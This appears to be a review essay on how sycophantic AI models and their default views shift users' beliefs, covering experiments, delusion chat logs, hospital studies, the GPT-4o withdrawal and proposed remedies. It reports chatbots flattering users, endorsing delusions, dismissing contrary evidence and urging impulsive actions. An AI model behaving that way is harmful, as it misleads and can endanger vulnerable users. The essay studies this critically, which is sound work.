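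However, distrust could matter more outside an experiment. Song and colleagues' participants had to stay with the chatbot they were given, but a user who dislikes the answer about her flu shot can close the chat, reword the question or try another assistant. If users do this, a blunt assistant may have less influence overall, even though it has more in each conversation.

The supportive chatbot also had an effect, leading people to use more agreeable expressions in the later discussion with another person. This may mean that someone whose opinion the chatbot has reinforced hears less disagreement afterwards.

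Naveed and Fain's results may be a sign that the model had a default view. Compared with the ordinary version of their chatbot, the accurate version moved people about 0.36 points toward disagreeing with the three proposals. GPT-5.4-mini may have been sceptical of the proposals. Or most participants may have already supported them, in which case a chatbot that objected to everyone's view would mostly have argued against the proposals. Asking the model for its opinion in fresh chats beforehand would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

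### From one session to four weeks

All the experiments on opinions described so far tested people within a single session. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had 992 participants talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the participant.

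People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful. These trends were similar in all three groups. Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. In the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the two versions instructed to personalise than from the control version. Willingness rose in all three groups over the five days, and the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire closed about half of the initial gap.

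If greater willingness to take advice means greater susceptibility, users would become more susceptible with use. An ideal Bayesian who forgets nothing would become less susceptible, because she grows surer of her view of the subject. A real user may also grow surer of the assistant, which would make her more susceptible. It is unclear which effect is stronger, because Akbulut and colleagues measured attitudes to the chatbot and its advice, not opinions about any issue. They also had no group that didn't use AI, so some of the change could come from getting used to the daily questions.

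Memory may also lead the assistant to adapt more to the user. People in every group revealed more personal details from day to day, and the increase was faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The more a user reveals, the more an assistant has to adapt to. People didn't report feeling that they had disclosed more to the chatbot with memory, so they may not have noticed.

Longer studies have looked mainly at relationships. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks, and finds that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day.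 When the conversations became personal, people's preferences shifted from other people toward AI.

In the DeepMind study, too, people who used the control version or the one with memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who used the version with a questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. None of these three studies measured whether people's opinions on an issue drifted, but they suggest that regular use can reduce contact with people who might correct such drift. For example, a user who raises her doubts about the flu shot with an assistant instead of her doctor loses a source of information that doesn't depend on what she typed.

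The experiments have not measured how much of a shift in opinion remains when the user returns. Suppose each conversation moves her 16% of the way toward the assistant's default view, the minimum that Jiang and colleagues' averages imply for people debating the standard chatbot. If she keeps all of that movement, ten conversations will close 83% of the gap. If she slips halfway back to her original view before each new conversation, she will never close more than about 14% of the gap, measured at the start of a conversation. Researchers would have to ask for users' views again before each new conversation to distinguish these two cases.

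## Records of real chatbot use

Chat logs and medical records can cover years of real use, far longer than any of the experiments. But nobody assigned these users to an assistant at random, and the people whose records researchers obtain are often unusual.

### Nineteen people with delusions

Mehta and colleagues used the logs of 19 people with delusional beliefs to estimate how quickly influence fades. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes those logs, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some users answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them.

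The researchers drew up a list of 28 features that a message might have and used Gemini 3 Flash to check every message for them. On average across users, 65% of the chatbot's messages affirmed or encouraged the user. Fewer endorsed a delusion, meaning an impossible or highly implausible idea presented as true and not as fiction or metaphor:

| Share of messages that... | Chatbot | User |
|---|---|---|
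| endorsed a delusion | 29% | 16% |
| treated the chatbot as conscious | 21% | 21% |
| raised themes such as awakening or emergence | 42% | 19% |
| expressed romantic interest | 9% | 6% |

Chatbots tend to write longer messages than users, so each message has more chances to match. Gemini also over-counted. People who checked a sample agreed with Gemini's label on 15 of the 18 messages it had marked as affirming and 9 of the 12 it had marked as a chatbot endorsing a delusion. They agreed on only 4 of the 13 it had marked as attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation, so the reported 37.5% rate for that feature is probably much too high.

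Moore and colleagues did not code any ordinary conversations for comparison. Chatbots can affirm users in those too, for example by praising their dinner plans, so the 65% doesn't show that these chatbots were more agreeable than usual.

### Which side raised the belief first

Moore and colleagues summarize some logs in which the user first raised the delusion and others in which the chatbot did, but they don't count how often each happened. One user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot made up a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together. A third came to believe they had found a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly.

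Some of the delusions began with fiction. One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love with it. Neither the user nor the chatbot had started with a false belief for the other to agree with.

Users also sometimes brought evidence against the delusion. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that cast doubt on its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

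Dohnány and colleagues offer a general explanation in *Technological folie à deux*, which Mehta and colleagues summarise. A *folie à deux* is a delusion that one person develops and another comes to share. In the chatbot version, a vulnerable user mentions a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced and gives the chatbot more to validate in the next message. Sceptics reply that the delusion might have developed anyway. People have also built delusions around radio and television, which don't adapt to what their audience believes.

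To compare these explanations, Mehta and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the logs, one in which only the user influences the chatbot and one in which each influences the other. The two-way model fitted much better. The chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's next ones even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, which they shouldn't if the chatbot were only echoing the user. The immediate effect of a delusional message was about 4.5 times as strong from user to chatbot as from chatbot to user, but after two or three turns the chatbot's message had the larger remaining effect.

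This is evidence for mutual reinforcement but not proof, because something outside the chat could produce the same pattern. For example, if a user stops sleeping and becomes more delusional over a week, the chatbot's replies may reflect the change without causing it and still help predict what the user writes next. The researchers note that an experiment could settle this but would be unethical.

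### How many cases doctors have found

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026) estimates that chatbot use worsened psychotic symptoms in 0.013% of mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. According to Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, researchers searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept the patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read their notes. The search left 73 of 215,712 mental health patients, and the researchers judged that a chatbot had worsened symptoms in 28 of them.

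In 18 of these 28 cases, the chatbot amplified distorted ideas that the patient already had. Only three cases seemed to involve a chatbot triggering symptoms in someone who had none. Such triggering is very hard to prove, especially from media reports, according to an interview published by Harvard University (2026).

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. This may be because new delusions are still weakly held, so a chatbot's agreement makes more difference. But hospital notes don't measure how firmly patients held their beliefs before the chats began.

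In the other large search, according to PsyPost, Danish researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings in more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025. Moore and colleagues report that it found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That is about 0.07% of the patients, or five times the American rate, but the Danish researchers counted other kinds of harm as well as psychosis.

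Both searches probably missed cases, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if somebody mentions it and a clinician writes it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, told Neuroscience News that they were seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". The searches may also have included patients who would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users in a given week, or 700 per million, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. This estimate and the Vanderbilt study's measure different things, although the study describes them as converging. OpenAI's includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with the chatbot, while the hospital's leaves out anyone who never sought treatment.

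The chat logs can't fill this gap, because Moore and colleagues only studied people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The logs are good evidence that amplification can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. A planned study by UCSF and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records, which could help show whether symptoms began before or after the chats.

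### Asking an assistant what to think

Most people who ask an assistant for personal advice never develop a delusion, but they may still let it decide what they think. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, measured how often people ask for a verdict instead of help with reaching their own. They call the first kind of request *oracle use*, and distinguish four tasks:

| Task | Oracle request | Alternative | Oracle share of requests |
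|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Is she upset? | What are some ways to read her message? | Over 90% |
| Making a moral or social judgement | Was my manager unfair? | What might make the criticism fair or unfair? | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | What should I do this evening? | What are my options? | 44% to 45% |
| Writing something | Write her a message for me | Make my draft warmer | 52% to 56% |

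The shares come from about 68,000 public prompts. Most are from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT between February 2023 and May 2024, and the rest are from a smaller collection made in 2026. A language model sorted the prompts, and it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The shares cover only personal questions that fitted one of the four tasks, which excludes most prompts, including those about facts or code.

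Public collections miss much of what people ask in private, so the researchers also recruited 52 Americans who donated chat histories containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The oracle share rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 between the share and time, which measures the consistency of the rise rather than its size. Requests for a decision or an interpretation became more common, and requests for options became less common. The donors were regular users of AI for personal matters, and only 52 of the 139 people who qualified completed the study, so the trend may not hold for the average user.

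Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role in which they used AI most. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions fourth, but it was first. They ranked asking for the considerations on each side second, but it was second to last. After seeing their results, one donor wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 planned to rely less on it for answers.

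These records show what people asked, but not whether they followed the answer or changed their minds. If a user adopts whatever verdict she gets, her susceptibility is close to 1, and her final belief depends on how the assistant reached it. For example, the question "Was my manager unfair?" suggests that she already suspects he was. An accommodating assistant will return that suspicion to her as a judgement, while one that ignores the wording will give her its default view. A user who asks for considerations on both sides is more likely to notice which of these is happening.

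The assistant's behaviour may also encourage users to ask such questions. Cheng and colleagues applied their method to 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a longer study of sycophantic AI, and found that models biased toward a particular perspective led to more oracle use.

AI companies have provided less evidence about how often their assistants displace users' judgement. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations are for emotional support, advice or companionship, but that figure doesn't measure how the conversations affect users. Cheng and colleagues cite a large analysis of real conversations in which users sometimes gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering exchanges, such as those where the assistant wrote the full text of a sensitive personal message. If a developer trains on these ratings, the next model may produce more such exchanges.

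### How retraining could lock in a belief

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspect that *lock-in* results when a model learns from its users, influences what they believe, and then learns from them again. Lock-in is a state in which one belief dominates a population so firmly that contrary evidence no longer shifts it.

In their mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each round works as follows:

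1. Each user makes a new measurement, which contains some random error.
2. The assistant combines the current beliefs of all the users and reports the result to each of them.
3. Each user combines this report with her own measurements, as if the assistant were an independent source.

The mistake is in step 3. The report already includes what the user told the assistant earlier, so she counts her own evidence twice. The assistant then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it back to everyone.

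How far this goes depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the assistant gives to each user's stated certainty, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the assistant's. For example, if λ₁ is 0.1 and a user has the certainty of fifty measurements, the assistant counts them as five. With N − 1 users and one assistant, each trip from the users to the assistant and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

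(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the truth if this product is at most 1, and never does if it is greater. With 100 users, both kinds of trust only need to be slightly above 0.1 to prevent the group from converging on the truth.

This happens because repeated evidence can outweigh new evidence. If the product is 0.9, each trip adds less weight to the first round of measurements, which never counts more than ten times. If it is 1.1, the first round counts about 1,280 times after fifty trips while a new round counts once, so users' new measurements come too late to matter.

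Each bus passenger in the earlier example started again from the same prior, so neither knowledge nor mistakes accumulated along the chain. The users in this model have no prior and forget nothing. Above the threshold, random errors in the early measurements therefore determine where the group settles, rather than a prior held by the users or the assistant.

Whether having millions of users makes the threshold easy to cross depends on how the assistant combines their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the assistant does the same and gives each user a weight of 1 / (N − 1), the number of users cancels out and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves. They also note that fact-checking and knowledge from sources other than users could counteract the loop.

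They then simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted another copy that had access to all their opinions. The four topics included population decline and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. On all four, the group's views converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, the average rose from about 0.5 to 0.9.

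Some of the copies already held extreme views at the start, so the group moved to an existing extreme. Because every participant was the same model, the group may have been moving toward that model's default view. A group of people with different priors might not converge like this.

### Narrower conversations after new versions

Qiu and colleagues searched a year of WildChat data, 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, for early signs of lock-in. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with general subjects at the top and specific ones at the bottom. Their main measure of diversity is higher the farther apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in this tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

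If models learn from users and then narrow what users think about, the trend in diversity should bend downward when a new version arrives, with diversity falling faster or rising more slowly. The main measure showed this bend at all three version changes with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo version, however, only two of six measures showed a significant downward bend. Over the whole year, diversity fell among conversations with GPT-4 but rose among those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

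A changing user base is one possible explanation. A gradual change shouldn't produce a sudden bend on the day of an update, but the update itself could attract some users and drive others away. The researchers therefore also compared the same people before and after updates, using the most active 1% of users. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the difference was significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main one.

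People may also have started to use the models for different tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that requests to interpret people and situations became more common in WildChat. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that users may also have used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for different tasks, but they doubt that this explains the large differences on value-laden subjects.

A harder problem is that a new version can change conversations without having learned anything from users. Suppose it answers questions about religion more cautiously than the old one. Users might ask fewer of them, and diversity would fall from the day of the update. Researchers can't distinguish this from a feedback loop from the data alone. The developer could tell the two apart by comparing a version retrained on users' conversations with an otherwise identical one that wasn't, but only if it assigned users to the versions at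 random.

Even a real fall in diversity would not necessarily mean that people agree more. If everyone started asking about abortion, the diversity score would fall, though they might disagree about it as much as ever. The researchers also didn't test whether users had become resistant to evidence. Such resistance would distinguish lock-in from a shared interest. They describe their results as early-stage evidence, which seems right, because the model shows how lock-in could happen but the WildChat data don't show that it has begun.

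### Where a model's priors come from

If retraining were making people think more like models, human errors should have become more like model errors after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this with questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and new technologies. Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the same questions, then compared how much the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of a "yes" in each of five subject areas.

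The human and model patterns had a correlation of 0.87 among questions resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 among later questions. In the earlier group, humans and models both overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points. Human forecasters therefore resembled the models before people could consult such models and, if anything, resembled them less afterwards.

Spiro concludes that the models inherited their biases from people, by learning from the same news and public debate that had shaped the forecasters' views. This is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Each compares only five averages, and the earlier one falls to about 0.55 without the technology questions. The later period had only 60 questions, and the change between the two periods was far from statistically significant.

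Shared outcomes may also explain part of the resemblance. If fewer technological events happened than anyone could reasonably have expected, people and models would both appear too optimistic about technology, even if they had nothing else in common. For the same reason, Spiro's finding that the three models' errors on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself show that the models think alike. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters independently toss a coin for each event to choose between 40% and 60%. Their errors would correlate at 0.96, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't.

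Spiro also looked for direct influence, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved slightly toward what the models predicted, but this could be because both were moving toward the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no significant effect. The study was too small to detect a modest one, and it tested for influence from models that did not yet exist when the forecasters made their second predictions in early 2023. Metaculus users were also much better forecasters than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

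Glickman and Sharot's experiment provides stronger evidence for inheritance. In it, a classifier learned a small human bias from people's labels and exaggerated it. Much of a language model's default view also comes from text that people wrote, though later training changes it.

This complicates the question of whose prior wins. A user with typical opinions may already share much of the assistant's prior, so her situation is closer to the original convergence theorem than to a chain of learners who disagree. If she moves toward the assistant's default view, she is partly moving toward what other people have written. When the assistant agrees with her before she has revealed her opinion, they may both have learned it from the same sources. Spiro worries that such agreement will keep people from correcting shared mistakes. The assistant confirms a bias that it learned from people like her,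 which a colleague with a different background might have challenged.

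## What reduces the drift

Developers can reduce the drift by making the assistant's answers shift less toward the user's views, or by keeping those views from carrying over into later chats. Developers and users can both bring in evidence that doesn't depend on what the user typed, and users can change how they ask questions. Most of the research is on the assistant's shift toward the user, which researchers can measure without recruiting participants.

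### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The quickest remedy for a sycophantic model is to withdraw it. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

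In OpenAI's account, the reward for thumbs-up ratings, better use of memory and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the positive results.

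OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy at the time, so having a rule wasn't enough. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release. The tests should catch another model as sycophantic as GPT-4o, but not one that slowly moves users toward its own view without flattering them, because they don't track what users believe.

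### Changing what training rewards

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers recruit more representative groups of raters and reweight the raters' comparisons they train on, so that the reward for agreement isn't concentrated on claims that need correcting. They didn't train a model on data changed in these ways. The right correction may also differ between datasets. In Chatbot Arena's public votes, the preference for agreeable replies was stronger when more was at stake for the user (16.3 points versus 7.8), while in Anthropic's data it was weaker (2.9 points versus 12.5).

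Developers can also write training examples in which the user's opinion makes no difference to the right answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested this on Google's PaLM models, which had been agreeing with obviously false sums. The training reduced this sycophancy, and it worked best when the examples left out claims that the model could not already classify as true or false.

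A more general version is consistency training, in which a model learns to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains the user's opinion. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, combined separate rewards for consistency, resisting pressure, keeping to the supplied context, not agreeing for its own sake and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It fell by up to 17 points on a separate test where users hinted at an answer, although the training included no such hints.

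The reward for correctness matters because a model that answers wrongly when it has no information about the user can still earn the consistency reward by giving everyone the same wrong answer.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

A model should keep a correct answer if the user merely says she thinks it is something else, and change a wrong one if she supplies good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. These were the changes for Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, in percentage points:

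| Trained to... | Gives up a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the user states the note as her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| do both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Before training, the model corrected about 80% of its wrong answers after reading a note. Training it only to resist pressure removed most of that ability.

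This was the largest loss in the study. Three of the models became more resistant on all four datasets. In 9 of those 12 cases, they also became less responsive to evidence on at least one of the two measures, though sometimes by only a point or two. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, already gave in least often, but the same training made it give in more. Training on both lessons at once was better but not dependable, improving both behaviours in 9 of 16 cases.

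Instructions can have the same side effect. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models system prompts that warned them only about deferring to the user. The models deferred less to the user, but they also adopted fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 among the commercial models.

The side effect may be avoidable. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. The method is plausibly more selective than an order to stand firm. Imagining the opposite remark cancels the effect of a user's certainty when she writes "I'm sure the shot gives you the flu", but if she describes an allergic reaction to last year's shot, the reaction remains a reason for caution whichever conclusion she draws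 from it.

### Instructions and neutral questions

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is easy, but studies disagree about how well it works. Bhalla and Gligorić found that it helped moderately and sometimes backfired. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of eight versions of Google's Gemini, reports better results for an instruction not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs. This instruction worked better than elaborate reasoning procedures in seven of the eight versions. It reduced the severity of sycophancy by 61% when the user wanted their ego validated, the category where the models were most vulnerable. It may have worked well because it named particular behaviours to avoid. The audit also suggests that a long reasoning procedure gives a model more opportunity to justify agreeing with the user.

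The UK's AI Security Institute tried changing the user's message instead. For *Ask Don't Tell*, its researchers wrote questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each one as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe...") and a conviction ("I am convinced..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in their replies to the questions, but their replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. The models also agreed more when the user sounded more certain.

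The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model received only the question.

A question can still lean one way, as with "are movies getting longer?", so the rewritten question needs to mention both possibilities. It also needs to keep the facts in the user's message. "Should I get the flu shot?" is a neutral version of the woman's message in the flu shot example, but it would be dangerous if it left out an allergic reaction she had mentioned. AISI tested the method only on single messages, using questions without a clear factual answer, so its results don't show how the method would work in a long conversation.

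Instructions given partway through a conversation seem to wear off. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, simulated users with delusional beliefs, mostly in conversation with Claude Haiku 5.5. He told the model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or had it assess its own behaviour. Each time, the model openly pushed back but returned to affirming the delusion within a few turns. The tests were small, but they suggest that an instruction has to remain in force throughout the conversation.

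### What OpenAI now asks of its models

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public rules for its models. The rules now follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer.

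Using memory to tailor replies is sensible if the model keeps preferences apart from facts. A user who prefers short answers should get them. If she also believes that the flu shot causes flu, the model should consider that belief when choosing which points to explain, but not when stating what causes flu.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new rules similar to the old ones in philosophy and practice. He also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so they help little in difficult cases. With sycophancy, the difficult cases are those where the user is partly right.

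### Memory and fresh chats

Turning memory off closes one route by which the user's opinions reach later replies, but it also loses much of what makes memory useful. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore included 100 tasks that required the model to use its memories. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the 18 models, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the memory tasks. Across the models, using memories well was only weakly related to avoiding their bad effects, so developers have to test for both.

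Storing less is a more selective remedy. Anthropic's default of not storing health, politics and religious beliefs keeps many opinions out of later chats, but also some relevant facts, such as an allergy. Moving a profile further from the user's message might also provide part of the benefit of deleting it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, profiles had a smaller effect when an unrelated conversation came between them and the message.

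A fresh chat also removes the assistant's earlier replies. This may matter more than removing the user's messages, since in the chat records of people with delusions, the chatbot's past messages had the strongest cumulative influence on what it wrote next. Luthra found that models that had affirmed claims in conversation correctly criticised the same claims when he presented each one by itself. A user who suspects that a long chat has gone wrong could paste its main claim into a new chat, with memory off and without saying whose claim it is.

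None of this resets the user. She arrives in the new chat with whatever she came to believe in the old one.

### Evidence from elsewhere

Evidence corrects drift best when nobody has chosen it to fit the user's guess. In the number puzzle, Batista and Griffiths found that people discovered the rule five times as often with random examples as with an ordinary assistant. According to the theory of chains, outside evidence also has to keep arriving, because the effect of one correction fades as later steps repeat the original bias.

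An assistant that searches the web can still select what it passes on. AISI's method of having one model write a neutral question for another might help if the second model also did the searching, because it could then choose sources without knowing what the user hoped to find. AISI didn't test this.

Opposing arguments can have lasting effects on belief. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories*, a report in a psychiatric publication, describes an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that addressed their particular evidence for it. After three rounds, their belief had fallen by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

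This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct false beliefs, but it also shows that a short conversation can shift people toward an assistant's position, and that the shift can last for months. The experiment doesn't show that the effect depends on the position being true. A model that argued just as well for a mistaken view might have a similar effect, though it would have less evidence to use.

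Other people are also a source of evidence, and the developer doesn't control them. In simulations, a few well-connected people could correct a whole network of friends. A doctor who has examined the user also knows things that the user never told the assistant.

### What users can do

Warnings made delusional spirals much rarer in Chandra and colleagues' simulations but didn't eliminate them, even though the simulated users were ideal reasoners.

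It is more practical to ask a question before stating a view, as AISI recommends. Asking for counter-evidence is also worthwhile, but the number puzzle suggests that it may be less effective than asking for a representative selection of the evidence. For example, a user could ask what the main studies of the flu shot found instead of asking for the best case against her opinion.

A user who writes down her view before asking the assistant can later check whether it has changed. People in the debates with GPT-4o underestimated how far it had moved toward them, and they may be no better at noticing changes in their own views. But the record doesn't prevent drift. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before seeing the algorithm's answer on every trial, and their answers still drifted toward its bias. The user should also keep the record outside the chat, so that the assistant doesn't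 have another statement of her opinion to agree with.

### A firmer assistant pulls harder toward its own view

Making the assistant yield less to the user also gives the assistant's default view more influence. In the linear model with a susceptibility of 0.1, the gap between the user's view and the default halves in about 34 exchanges when the assistant's accommodation c is 0.8, but in about 8 when c is 0.2.

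The remedy can also change where the user ends up. Suppose she starts at 40, the default is 90, and she slips 5% of the way back to her original view after each exchange. She settles at 54 with a c of 0.8 and at 70 with a c of 0.2. The less sycophantic assistant therefore leaves her 16 points closer to the truth if the default is right, but 16 points further away if the truth is at 40. On a question of taste or values, it makes her more like the assistant's other users, and whether that is an improvement depends on what one thinks of the default.

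The case for reducing accommodation is much stronger when c is above 1, because the assistant is then pushing the user beyond her own view and away from its default. That is hard to defend no matter whose view should prevail. Reducing c from 1.2 to 0.8 stops this amplification, while reducing it further to 0.2 mainly speeds up her movement toward the assistant's default.

How much a firmer assistant would change the drift depends on the task. The Pander Score tests put c at 0.07 or less for several flagship models in ordinary conversation, so making them firmer would hardly change how fast users move toward the default. Lowering c from 0.07 to zero would shorten the halving time by about half an exchange. With these models, the content of the default view now matters more than the remaining sycophancy. Accommodation was much higher when models wrote something for the user, so there is more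 room for improvement there.

The trade-off gets worse when an assistant stops responding to evidence. If it ignores both the user's opinion and her evidence, she can't correct it even when she knows better, and it will repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks.

### Balance, several assistants and disclosure

One proposal is for the assistant to present contested questions without taking a side. Song and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this, since a balanced chatbot changed people's opinions less than one that opposed them. But balance is still a kind of default. If the replies imply that the truth lies in the middle, users on both sides will drift toward it. An assistant that presents each side's best arguments and lets users decide avoids pulling them toward the middle, but the arguments it picks will still influence them.

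Showing both sides equally is a mistake when the evidence is lopsided. In the vaccine simulations, a hundred randomly chosen reports would make a doubtful user almost certain that the vaccine is safe. If the assistant instead gave her fifty reports for each side, her doubt would not change. Somebody therefore has to decide which questions are contested, and that decision is also part of the model's default view.

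A user could also consult several assistants. This helps only if their defaults differ, and the chatbots that scored American presidents' actions rarely disagreed about whether an action was good or bad. She might also try several and keep the one that agrees with her, which would bring back the selection of evidence she was trying to avoid. It would be safer to choose the assistants in advance and read all their answers.

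*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) proposes a public register of models' biases. Independent auditors would run the same tests on each new version, and regulators could require that no version be more biased than the last. Developers would also keep old models available and give auditors access to successive stages of training, to help them trace where a bias came from. The proposal is mainly about social biases such as racism, but auditors could measure default views on public questions in the same way. They would have to repeat the tests often, since Mistral's chatbot changed its scores of presidents mid-month with little or no sign to its users.

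It is less clear that disclosure would protect users. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which people followed a moderately biased AI's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. That is a reason to disclose moderate biases, but it doesn't show that disclosure would work. Rathje and colleagues' participants recognised that the chatbot questioning their views was biased, but it still made them less certain. Disclosure might be more useful to journalists and regulators, who can pressure a developer, than to a user during a conversation.

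After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users across every culture. Letting people choose the assistant's personality is reasonable if it affects only tone. If they could also choose its position on vaccines, many would choose the one they already held, and the assistant would be sycophantic at their request.

### Whether people will accept a less agreeable assistant

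A remedy won't last if it drives users away. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found them nearly 50% more sycophantic than people. Users preferred and trusted the sycophantic replies, so the researchers argue that developers have an incentive not to reduce sycophancy.

Naveed and Fain told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy above agreement. It accepted the user's framing in 20% of its replies to personal questions and opinions, compared with 50% for the ordinary version. The two did about equally well on ordinary exam questions, but people rated the firmer version lower on a five-point scale, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

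The firmer version also didn't produce visibly better work. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People using the firmer version added about 15 words, compared with 9 for those using the ordinary one, but their final emails were no better. Users who see no improvement have little reason to put up with the criticism.

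The objection is weaker than it looks because people in these experiments didn't always want more agreement than ordinary assistants already give. If they disliked only the firmer version's manner, a developer could fix that by changing its wording.

### Which remedies researchers have tested on people

The conspiracy experiment is the clearest test of a remedy's effect on people's beliefs over time because it included a follow-up after two months. Naveed and Fain's instruction and Batista and Griffiths's random examples were also tested on people, but each test lasted a single session. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o affected far more people than any experiment, but the company's account includes no measurements of whether users' views had shifted or shifted back.

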